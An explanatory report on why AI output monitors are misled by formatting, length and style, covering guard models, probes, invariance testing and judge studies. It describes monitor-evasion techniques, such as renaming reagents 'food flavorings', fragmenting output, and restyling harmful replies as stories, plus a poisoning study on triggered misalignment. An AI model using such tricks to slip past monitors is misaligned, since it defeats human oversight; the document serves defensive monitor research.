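# Making monitors of AI outputs robust to formatting, length and style

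## What output monitors are and how surface features mislead them

An output monitor is a classifier that checks whether an AI system's reply is harmful or a misuse of the system. Its input usually includes the user's request as well as the reply. Companies run monitors alongside products built on large language models. When a monitor flags a reply, the surrounding software can cut the reply off, replace it with a safe message, or let it finish and queue it for review. Researchers also use monitors outside products, to count how often a model under test writes something harmful.

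Most deployments also screen the request before the model answers, but this can miss harmful answers to innocent requests, which only a classifier that checks the answer can catch. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, gives the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

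Monitors learn from examples, and in most datasets the harmful and harmless replies differ in appearance as well as in content. A classifier can score well on such data by using length, layout or tone. It then fails on harmful text written in the style of the harmless examples, or the reverse.

### Three kinds of monitor

A safety judge is a language model that labels replies safe or unsafe. The simplest kind is a general chat model that gets a grading instruction, the request and the reply, with no extra training. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Style Over Substance* that automatic judges produce the numbers behind safety leaderboards and published jailbreak success rates (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). The judges in their paper assess one reply at a time. Other judges compare two replies and pick the safer one. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and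 Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 models this task.

A guard model is a language model trained specifically to moderate prompts or replies. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes several that anyone can download. Llama Guard labels prompts and replies safe or unsafe, often with a policy category; WildGuard also reports whether the reply is a refusal; ShieldGemma covers a set of major risk categories. All of them judge finished text, which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes makes it almost impossible to intervene while the model is still writing. A streaming guard instead scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears. For example, HaloGuard 2.0 estimates after each token the probability that the reply so far is unsafe, and flags the reply when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70.

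Guard models also differ in how much of the conversation they read. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained one classifier to read only the prompt and another to read only the reply. They preferred trained classifiers to prompted ones because training let them fix weaknesses systematically and could reduce running costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers later got around this split by telling the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which could make a reply look harmless to a classifier that hadn't read the instruction. The replacement classifier reads the reply in the context of the prompt. Paid testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query in the new system, though the counts are small (2 in 226,000 queries,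 against 13 in 695,000 for the old system).

An activation probe does not read text at all. It is a small classifier that takes as input the internal activations of the monitored model, the numbers that the model computes while it processes a conversation. In the usual linear form the score at token t is

score(t) = σ(w · h(t) + b),

where h(t) is the vector of activations at that token, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Since the monitored model has computed h(t) anyway, a probe costs almost nothing to run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, put the overhead at about 0.1% of the main model's computation, a figure they call illustrative, against roughly 25% for a large separate classifier. Their probes saw activations from the prompt only. HaloGuard 2.0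 also ends in a linear layer of this form, but that layer sits on the guard's own network and so counts as part of a guard model.

Deployed systems combine these parts. In the production design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a linear probe scores every exchange while the reply is being written and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which averages the probe's score with a trained classifier's. Only the second stage can refuse, so the design can tolerate many false alarms from the probe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar system that layers refusals by the model, system-level classifiers and offline detection, and says the company added activation classifiers against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. It also warns users that the checks will sometimes stop legitimate work.

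### Nuisance features and shortcuts

A nuisance feature is a property of a text that can change without changing whether the text is harmful. Length, bullet points, an apology at the start and a chatty closing line are typical candidates. A spurious correlation is a statistical link, in the training data, between a nuisance feature and the harm label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write the link as

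P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

where Y is the label and A the attribute: once you know that a reply has bullets, the odds that its label is "harmful" change. The inequality on its own would also hold for an attribute that matters, such as the presence of a working recipe for a poison. What makes a correlation spurious is the further judgement that the attribute has no business affecting the label, and the formula cannot supply that judgement.

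A shortcut is a spurious correlation that the trained classifier relies on. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence contradicts the other, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction", with an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava stress that this does not show whether a particular model trained on MNLI uses the word. To find out, one has to remove the word without changing the meaning and check whether the prediction changes. Papers use these terms inconsistently. For example, *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses "spurious correlation" for the model's dependence itself, which this report calls a shortcut.

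### The invariance condition

Let x be a text, typically a request with its reply, and let f(x) be the monitor's verdict. Let T be any change to x that leaves its harmfulness as it was, such as turning a bulleted list into a paragraph with the same steps. The goal is

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every such T.

Veitch and colleagues give a causal version. Z is the information that should not influence the prediction, and X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except in cases of probability zero. If Z is layout, X(z) might be a reply in bullets and X(z′) the same reply in prose.

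Ordinary data contains only one version of each conversation, so testers have to create the second version themselves and check that the rewriting did not remove the harm. Zhou and colleagues avoid rewriting by adding fixed sentences around an unchanged reply. They then compare the share of verdicts that change (the flip rate) with how often the judge's verdict changes on identical text (the noise floor).

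Invariance is not enough, because a monitor that calls everything safe is perfectly invariant. The monitor's verdict must also change when the content changes from harmless to harmful. Lenin and colleagues test this with matched pairs, in which one prompt has a safe and an unsafe answer. After its first round of training, their guard handled only 13.9% of held-out pairs correctly, because it had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignored the reply. They also report that relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as safe, with no unsafe counterparts, led the guard to treat whole topics as safe. The false alarm rate halved, but recall, the share of harmful replies caught, fell by 17 percentage points.

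### Which changes leave harm unchanged

The choice between bullets and paragraphs is clearly a matter of style. A token refusal, such as "I can't help with that" in front of a complete set of harmful instructions, is harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues separate additions that only change the tone, such as a disclaimer or moralising, from additions that make a new claim, and they put the token refusal in the second group. They concede that a critic can fairly object to calling it "style", since the refusal changes what the message asserts even though it removes nothing from it.

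They nonetheless count a changed verdict as an error, because all the harmful text is still there. Lenin and colleagues apply the same principle to their training data, labeling a reply that refuses and then gives the procedure as unsafe from the point where the procedure begins. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant likewise treat an added apology as irrelevant to safety. This seems right for a monitor meant to keep dangerous information from a user, because the user can skip the apology or refusal and read the rest.

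The principle is less certain when a text is harmful because of what it asserts. One of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's examples is a request for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. Putting an apology before the tweets changes little, but a preface explaining why each claim is false would arguably change what the reply as a whole asserts.

Length can also reflect real differences in substance. Veitch and colleagues observe that an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed product review, which really is more helpful, so part of the link between enthusiasm and helpfulness is genuine. Similarly, a longer harmful answer may contain more usable detail. Length is a nuisance feature only when the substance stays fixed, so Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant test it by having a model reword replies at greater length with the same meaning. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide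 what counts as spurious for the intended use, and a developer must decide this before an invariance test is meaningful.

### How the correlation enters the data

Veitch and colleagues name two ways a feature and a label can become linked without either causing the other. One is confounding, where a common cause affects both. In safety data, an obvious common cause is whether the model refuses or complies. Refusals are safe and usually short and apologetic, while compliant answers tend to be long and structured, and are harmful if the request was harmful. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant add that an offer to help with something else often follows a refusal, so the offer also becomes associated with safety. They also show how this makes evaluation less reliable. If 80% of the safe replies in a human-labelled dataset contain an apology, high agreement between a judge and the human labels cannot show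 whether the judge recognises safety or apologies.

The other mechanism is selection, where the rule for including an example depends on both the feature and the label. For example, a developer might keep only the harmful replies that an automatic grader scores as very detailed. If the grader gives higher scores to replies with numbered steps, such replies will be common in the harmful half of the dataset, even if the model did not tend to write them.

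Synthetic data can also lead monitors to rely on surface features. Because real harmful examples are scarce, developers often generate them with a single language-model pipeline and take harmless examples from somewhere else. Any features peculiar to the pipeline's writing then predict the label. Lenin and colleagues had this problem when they built pairs of safe and unsafe answers to correct their guard. In an early version, the safe and unsafe answers came from different generator models. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the guard's average score on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of the gap to the guard having learned to distinguish the generators, and they later used the same generator for both answers. Sharma and colleagues had one model write both harmful and harmless outputs for each synthetic request, then filtered out accidental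 refusals, which removes one obvious stylistic cue. A more aggressive remedy is domain randomisation, which varies nuisance features so widely in training that they carry no information about the label.

The structure of a reply can mislead a monitor as much as its wording can. Of the 144,721 unsafe replies in HaloGuard 2.0's first training set, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. A guard trained on them could classify a reply from the prompt alone and gained little from processing the rest of the reply.

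### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer collects 500 harmful and 500 harmless replies. Bullet points appear in 90% of the harmful replies and 10% of the harmless ones. A monitor that flags any reply with bullets would catch 450 of the harmful replies and pass 450 of the harmless ones, making it 90% accurate. A test set drawn from the same collection would confirm that accuracy without revealing that the monitor checks only for bullets, not harm.

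After the product launches, users with harmful aims ask for stories and emails, so only 20% of harmful replies have bullets. The assistant formats most ordinary answers as lists, so 60% of harmless replies have bullets. The rule therefore catches 20% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 60% of harmless ones.

Harmful replies are also rare in real use. If one in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 replies include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. The rule flags 20 of the harmful replies and 59,940 of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is 20 out of 59,960, or about 0.03%. A reviewer who picked replies at random would find harm three times as often.

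| | Training collection | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies with bullets | 90% | 20% |
| Harmless replies with bullets | 10% | 60% |
| Harmful replies missed | 10% | 80% |
| Harmless replies flagged | 10% | 60% |
| Precision if 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful | 0.9% | 0.03% |

In the bottom row, rarity alone would reduce precision to 0.9%, even if replies in use looked exactly like those in training. The change in style reduces it further, to 0.03%.

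### Measuring the errors

The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the monitor passes as safe, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. In the example, the false negative rate rises from 10% to 80% and the false positive rate from 10% to 60%. Most monitors produce a score and flag texts that reach a chosen threshold, so both rates depend on that threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

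To compare monitors fairly, researchers often fix the false positive rate. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless texts, then report the share of harmful texts it flags, called the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. Even 1% is high for a monitor that blocks replies. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, even a monitor that catches every harmful reply would raise about ten false alarms for each true one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the threshold of their context-reading classifier so that it refused 0.1% of a public set of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

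Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), doesn't use a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This makes it a poor guide to how a monitor performs at a particular threshold. Suppose another invented monitor scores every harmful text above 95% of the harmless texts, but scores the other 5% highest of all because of their bulleted layout. Its AUC is 0.95, but a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless texts would be above every harmful text's score, so the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is zero.

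In their study of probes that read prompts, Cunningham and colleagues say that ordinary AUC is unreliable at low false positive rates for a similar reason, and that detection at a single false positive rate is too noisy. They instead use AUC on a logarithmic scale, restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, which gives strict thresholds far more weight.

The source of the threshold also matters. A researcher who recomputes it on each new test set fixes the false positive rate at 1%, and so doesn't see the many false alarms that a threshold carried over from training would have caused. Lenin and colleagues use one decision rule for all their benchmarks because a deployed guard cannot know which distribution a request comes from. They found that using a separate threshold for each benchmark would have inflated their average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by about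 three points.

Averages over a whole test set can also hide a failure on one kind of text. Some decision rules for streaming guards need a long run of high scores before they fire, so they cannot catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Lenin and colleagues point out that overall F1 does not reveal this failure, since few benchmarks contain many answers that short. Reporting errors separately for each suspected nuisance feature, such as short versus long replies or bulleted versus plain ones, addresses this problem.

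### Natural shift and deliberate attack

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it is used on. Much of it is unintentional, as when a new model version uses more tables or the product reaches users who write differently. The problem predates chatbots. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) found that ordinary text classifiers lost between 10% and 37% in accuracy on counterfactual examples written by people.

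Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain causal assumptions, the invariant predictor that does best on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on new data in which only the spurious association has changed. The theorem also requires the overall share of each label to stay the same, which is routinely untrue for monitors. For example, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on a set that was half harmful, but assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of real traffic. An invariant monitor would therefore still need a threshold chosen for the traffic it will monitor.

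Under natural shift, the changes T occur as often as they do in ordinary use, and the relevant measure is the average error rate. A deliberate attacker instead searches for a single T that works and uses it every time, so a weakness that affects one reply in 10,000 by accident can affect all of the attacker's. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant set aside optimised attack phrases because such phrases are unlikely to appear in the output of a model that nobody is manipulating, whereas apologies are common there.

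Attackers of a deployed system change the form of a reply by asking the model to write it differently, rather than by editing it themselves. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe an attack in which the prompt scatters a forbidden question through computer code and tells the model to answer with a pair of brackets between every two characters. Distortions that heavy make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly under normal conditions, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that fragmented the request and disguised the output. Asking for prose without bullets, or for an apology at the top, probably lowers quality very little, so attackers have good reason to look for stylistic features that mislead the monitor.

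Good results on held-out data are therefore weak evidence that a monitor will withstand attack. The probes of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did well on jailbreaks that human testers had written, but those testers were attacking other classifiers and did not know the probes existed. The researchers ask for fresh attacks aimed at the probes before anyone relies on the scores.

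## Which feature a classifier learns when harm and style coincide

Suppose every harmful reply in a training set is a bulleted list and every harmless reply is plain prose. A classifier that detects harm and one that detects bullets would get the same score on this data, so the labels don't favor learning either feature over the other. Real training sets are rarely this extreme, but the extreme case shows which feature a classifier learns when either would fit the labels.

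A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, describes contests of this kind between 37 features of text. The classifiers read short synthetic passages, not real replies from an assistant. Harmfulness, lying and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest features, while the language of the passage was among the strongest.

### Testing on held-out combinations

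One experiment tested whether a fine-tuned model would learn to classify text by its language or by whether it was code. In the training data, every passage in category X was Spanish code and every passage in category Y was English prose. The test set contained Spanish prose and English code. The model put the Spanish prose in X, not the English code, so it had learned to classify by language.

The same test for a monitor would look like this:

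| | Bulleted list | Plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | In training, labelled harmful | Held out |
| Harmless | Held out | In training, labelled harmless |

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a general version of the method. The tester labels each test example once for every candidate feature, then computes the classifier's accuracy under each set of labels. If the features are unrelated in the test set, accuracy should be high for the feature the classifier learned and close to chance for the others. For example, a bullet detector tested on equal numbers of all four combinations of harm and bullets would be right about bullets nearly every time and right about harm half the time. On the two held-out combinations alone, it would be wrong about harm nearly every time. The method needs labels for the nuisance feature, so it can only find shortcuts the tester has thought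 of.

The 37 features ranged from surface marks to content. Some were exact marks a program could add, such as all capitals, a fixed closing sentence or leetspeak (replacing letters with numbers, such as 4 for a). Others were matters of style, such as hedging or a formal register, or of structure, such as telling a story instead of explaining a topic. The content features included refusal, lying, sycophancy and harmfulness. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could form all four combinations. The author trained on each of these pairs both ways round (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which made 1,326 contests.

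Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each one for both features. Both categories drew on the same pool of topics, so a classifier could not succeed by learning the subject. The passages had matching lengths in the held-out combinations but not in the training data, which left length as a possible extra cue. But length predicted the winner of a contest only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

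The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained three kinds of classifier on it:

- A full fine-tune adjusted all the model's weights. The prompt showed the passage, told the model that it belonged to category X or Y, and asked for the letter. It did not explain what X and Y meant.
- A mean-pooled probe was a linear activation probe on the model's activations for the passage, averaged over all tokens.
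- A decision-token probe was a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model was about to answer.

### Feature strength

The author scored each contest between features A and B by how strongly the classifier followed A over B, averaged over the two held-out combinations. This score, D(A, B), is positive when the classifier follows A and negative when it follows B. It is measured in nats (the natural logarithm of the odds), so 0 nats means even odds and 5 nats means odds of about 150 to 1.

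A single number for each feature, its strength s, predicts these results fairly well:

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with one number per player and an expected result that depends on the difference between the two players' numbers. To test the model, the author left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to all the others and predicted the missing result. The out-of-sample fit was 0.74 for fine-tuning and 0.85 for probes, where 1 is perfect. The model predicted the correct winner for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes.

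Leetspeak and language, which are visible throughout a passage, had some of the highest strengths. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and the writer's references to being an AI had some of the lowest. For probes, the ranking hardly changed across four other models from three families, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on a sample of 100 pairs. Fine-tuning rankings were less consistent across models, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92.

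Model size made some difference. The author repeated the contests involving safety features on Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. Under fine-tuning, all the safety features became stronger, harmfulness most of all, but as a group they still ranked near the bottom. A deployed guard model may therefore do better than the small model in the main experiments, though probes gained less from the larger size.

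The low rank of harmfulness may not carry over fully to output monitors. A passage counted as harmful if following its advice would probably cause real harm to someone's health, finances or legal position. Such a passage can closely resemble sound advice on the same topic, and the design matched harmful and harmless passages by topic. In a typical monitor's training data, by contrast, harmful replies tend to concern weapons or hacking and harmless ones cooking or homework. A classifier can separate these groups much more easily, but it could do so by topic without judging harm at all, much as the guard built by Lenin and colleagues came to treat whole topics as safe. Matching the topics makes harm harder to learn, but without it developers cannot be sure that the classifier has learned harm rather than topic.

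### Why probes follow the larger activation difference

For the mean-pooled probe, the strength of a feature is roughly how far it moves the model's average activations. To see why, let a be the difference between the mean activations of passages with feature A and passages without it, and let b be the same difference for feature B. If the two effects add, and every training passage in category X has both features while every passage in category Y has neither, the means of the two categories differ by a + b. A linear probe with strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) uses approximately this difference as its weights.

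A held-out passage that has A but not B lies, on average, at (a − b)/2 from the midpoint between the categories. Its score is therefore

½(a + b) · (a − b) = ½(|a|² − |b|²).

The mixed terms cancel, so the probe follows whichever feature has the longer difference vector, even when the two vectors overlap. This has the form of the additive model, with a strength of ½|a|² for each feature. The real relation is only approximate, because averaging discards token order and the effects of two features do not add exactly.

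For example, suppose the activations have two dimensions, one that tracks style and one that tracks harm. Texts in the style of the harmful training examples average +2 on the style dimension, and texts in the harmless style average −2. Harmful texts average +0.5 on the harm dimension, and harmless texts average −0.5. Individual texts vary around these averages with a variance of 1 on each dimension. In training, every harmful text has the harmful style and every harmless text has the harmless style, so the mean is (2, 0.5) for harmful texts and (−2, −0.5) for harmless ones. The classifier's fitted weights are proportional to the difference between these means, (4, 1), and its threshold is zero.

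| Text | Style | Harm | Score: 4 × style + 1 × harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, harmful style | +2 | +0.5 | +8.5 | Flagged |
| Harmless, harmless style | −2 | −0.5 | −8.5 | Passed |
| Harmful, harmless style | −2 | +0.5 | −7.5 | Passed |
| Harmless, harmful style | +2 | −0.5 | +7.5 | Flagged |

The probe gets both held-out combinations wrong, by nearly as wide a margin as it gets the training combinations right. Allowing for the scatter, it would classify about 97% of harmful texts in the harmless style as harmless. The harm dimension contains information, but it adds little to style in training. On data like the training set, harm alone would give only 69% accuracy, while style alone gives 97.7% and the two together give 98.0%.

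Making the harmful texts more blatant helps only a little. Doubling the harm averages to +1 and −1 would change the weights to (4, 2) and raise the score of a harmful text in the harmless style from −7.5 to −6, so the text would still pass. The LessWrong experiment had a similar result with real activations. Intensifying the losing feature, for example by making every sentence an outrageous lie, moved the probes toward it by an average of 0.22 nats but changed the winner in only one of 663 contests.

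The derivation also suggests that which way round the features are paired in training should not matter, because swapping the pairing leaves ½(|a|² − |b|²) unchanged. The probe results fit this, but fine-tuned models were less regular. One fine-tuned on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned mood, while one fine-tuned on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The author could not explain why.

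### Naming the intended feature during training

The neutral prompt didn't define the categories, so strictly speaking a classifier that learned language instead of code had made no mistake. In a second set of runs, the prompt named the intended feature. For numerical density, for example, it told the model to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contained and to ignore everything else.

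Naming a feature in the prompt worked fairly well for fine-tuning. In the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of a pair and a named feature, the classifier moved toward the named feature. This was also true most of the time when the classifier had favored the other feature, which is the case that matters to a developer. Naming a feature that was already very strong, such as leetspeak, sometimes moved the classifier away from it. At 27 billion parameters, naming worked even for difficult features such as lying. However, these results only show the direction of the change, and a classifier can move toward harm while still mostly following style.

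Naming hardly affected the mean-pooled probes. The model gave a different answer after reading the instruction, but the probes only had access to the activations on the passage. Those barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced them.

The author suggests that a fine-tuned classifier may be easier to steer than a probe when a developer can't fully remove the correlation between harm and style from the data. Writing the definition of harm into the training prompt takes almost no effort, so it seems worth doing for any guard model. This is different from wording the rubric for a prompted judge, which hasn't been trained on the correlated data.

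Fine-tuning responded more to intensity as well. The average shift was 3.7 nats, enough to change which feature won in 58% of the closest contests, although many contests were far too one-sided for that. In one case, the training data paired an emotional tone with lies and a flat tone with true statements. The classifier then put a flat passage about tides driven by clockwork engines under the Atlantic, in which every sentence was false, in the flat, truthful category with odds of about 270 to 1.

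Fine-tuning was also less stable. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of training runs produced a classifier that gave the same label to nearly every passage. Retraining on identical data sometimes changed which feature the model learned, so developers who fine-tune a guard should test the exact version they will deploy.

### How far to trust the experiment

A human designed these experiments and wrote the post. An automated research system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did part of the work of running them, and much of the rest was done with the coding tool Claude Code. The author says the AI came up with essentially no interesting ideas and often misinterpreted instructions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly found that agents working alone lacked the judgement for such projects.

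The author checked the work mainly by reading the AI's write-ups, running an automated reviewer and confirming on a sample that the code reproduced the main numbers. Nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct.

The author's biggest worry is how the passages were generated, since they were only spot-checked. This matters most for the safety features. Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained not to give harmful advice, so its examples of such advice may be tame, which would make harmfulness look weaker than it is. The intensity runs partly address this concern, since more extreme passages seldom changed the result. The harmfulness contests would still be worth repeating with passages from people or from a model without safety training.

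### When the correlation is only partial

In the main LessWrong contests, both features predict the label perfectly. In most real data, harm predicts the label almost perfectly because the annotators were labelling harm, while a feature such as bullets might match the label 90% of the time. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). Because the contests hold predictivity equal, they measure only something like availability. They don't show how much less predictive a strong nuisance feature must become before a classifier learns harm instead.

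Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, also asked why fine-tuned language models often rely on cruder cues when probes can decode rich linguistic features from the pre-trained model. They hypothesized that two quantities predict which feature a model uses: how easily a probe can decode it after pre-training, and how often it occurs with the label in the fine-tuning data.

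The invented example can show how the two quantities trade off if the averages stay the same but style matches harm in only some of the training texts. A standard linear discriminant fitted to these texts weights each dimension by the difference between the category means divided by the variance within a category.

| Training texts whose style matches their harm | Weight on style, with harm at 1 | Average score of a harmful text in harmless style |
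|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | −7.50 |
| 90% | 1.31 | −2.12 |
| 75% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 60% | 0.17 | +0.17 |

The classifier's weight on style falls quickly once the training data includes exceptions, but the average harmful text in the harmless style still passes until style matches harm in fewer than about 65% of examples. Reducing the correlation from perfect to strong would therefore improve the scores without correcting the verdict on a typical text of this kind. The exact threshold depends on the invented averages, and a more visible harm feature would raise it.

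Some contests in the LessWrong post also included counterexamples, which were passages from the held-out combinations labeled according to the weaker feature. For both fine-tuning and probes, the outcome depended on the number of counterexamples in the training set, not the fraction they made up. The simple calculation above depends only on fractions, so it cannot explain this result. The reason may be that a large model can fit every training example, so a modest number of examples whose labels only harm explains is enough to constrain it. If the finding holds for monitors, a developer with a very large dataset would not need to rebalance all of it.

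In another variation, the author added a full set of examples of one of the two missing combinations to the training data. For a monitor, this would mean adding harmful prose to the existing harmful lists and harmless prose, then testing on harmless lists. Across the 663 pairs, the change moved almost every classifier toward the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and corrected the classification of the remaining combination in 69% of cases. The correction failed systematically when the original gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats. Most of the failures involved safety features such as lying, and the extra data had almost no effect when the competing feature was leetspeak.

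A plausible explanation for these failures is that the classifier learned to flag any reply that is harmful or has bullets. That rule fits all three training combinations perfectly, but it wrongly flags every harmless list. Only harmless lists in the training data can rule it out, so a developer needs both missing combinations, harmful replies without bullets and harmless replies with them. Randomising the style of every example is one way to supply both.

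The architecture also affects how strongly a model favours available features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* measures this bias by comparing how much a trained classifier and an optimal classifier rely on each feature. It finds more bias in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and still more in deeper models. Linear probes on language models don't necessarily have less of this bias than fine-tuned guards, because they read activations that a deep nonlinear network has already computed. If that network represents style more prominently than harm, the probe starts with the same imbalance.

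Adding clean data does not always help. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples in which a task, a trigger and an unwanted trait always occurred together, and the models did not learn the trait. When they added similar examples with neither the trigger nor the trait, the models learned to show the trait when the trigger was present. In one experiment, the trigger was a system prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on the bad examples alone, a model given this prompt produced misaligned responses 7% of the time, about the same as before training. When the bad examples made up only 20% of the data, the rate was 16%.

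In their explanation, regularisation first favours attributing the trait to the task, and the clean examples then rule out the task, leaving the trigger. They studied how models behave, not how monitors classify, but the same reasoning applies to a monitor's training data. If all the harmful replies have bullets, a monitor can still learn that bullets mean harm however much harmless prose is added, because only harmful prose or harmless lists contradict that rule.

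## Two 2025 tests of safety judges: restyled replies and added apologies

The contests between features used short passages that a model wrote for the experiment. Two studies from 2025 tested for the same fault in judges that researchers already used, on real replies from chat models. Both changed the form of a reply, tried to keep its harmfulness fixed, and checked whether the verdict changed. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite whole replies in a new style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, whose judges pick the safer of two replies, mostly added a fixed piece of text, such as an apology, without changing the rest of the reply.

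### Rewriting replies as lists, news and stories

Eiras and colleagues at Dynamo AI tested four openly available judges that label one reply at a time. Three were the guard models Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. The fourth was the classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreak attacks. This classifier is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

The researchers drew 100 replies, half harmful and half harmless, from the 300 in JailbreakBench that three people had labelled for harm by majority vote. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, then rewrote each reply three times: as a bulleted list, in a formal news tone and as a story. The researchers told it to change only the style and to keep all the information and the same keywords. In the paper's example, a numbered list of ways to infiltrate a government agency becomes a melodramatic story about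 sinister forces.

Rewriting a reply can accidentally remove the harm, so the researchers had a person who hadn't seen the original labels label the rewritten replies. The new labels matched the original ones for all 100 lists, 99 of the 100 news versions and all 100 stories. The judges' verdicts changed more than the human labels did. Each cell below gives the false negative rate, then the false positive rate.

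| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.06 |

Rewriting replies as stories raised the false negative rate by 0.24 for HarmBench, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives 0.12 for WildGuard, but that is the resulting rate, not the rise.) These three judges also flagged fewer harmless stories, so part of the effect is a general lean toward rating stories "safe". This lean may explain most of WildGuard's change, as it had five more misses and three fewer false alarms. HarmBench had 12 more misses and only four fewer false alarms, so it also became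 worse at telling harmful from harmless replies. Llama Guard 3 shifted slightly toward "unsafe". A single rule for stories, such as a lower threshold, therefore wouldn't fix the problem for all four judges.

Reformatting replies as bullet points had little effect, and slightly improved every judge's accuracy. This is only weak evidence that the judges ignore bullets, because chat models often answer requests for instructions with a list, as in the paper's example, and reformatting a list as bullet points is a small change. The news and storytelling versions moved replies further from their usual form. A judge that had learned to associate harm with step-by-step instructions would probably miss harmful stories, but the study did not examine the judges' training data.

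The human labels only record whether a reply is harmful, so a story that had lost some practical detail but was still harmful would get the same label. A judge's decision to pass that vaguer version might be partly justified. Labels on a graded scale would show whether stories had become less harmful in this way.

### What 50 harmful replies can show

Each false negative rate is based on 50 harmful replies, so a single reply changes it by 0.02. HarmBench missed 6 of the originals and 18 of the stories. The separate 95% confidence intervals are about 0.06 to 0.24 for the originals and about 0.24 to 0.50 for the stories. The rise is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than the measured 0.24.

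Because both versions contain the same 50 replies, a paired test uses the data better. It ignores replies that got the same verdict twice and asks whether the changed verdicts go mostly one way. The paper only gives totals, but these limit what could have happened. If no missed reply became a caught one, then 12 verdicts changed and all 12 were new misses. The probability of a split that uneven, if either direction were equally likely, is

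p = 2 × (1/2)¹² ≈ 0.0005.

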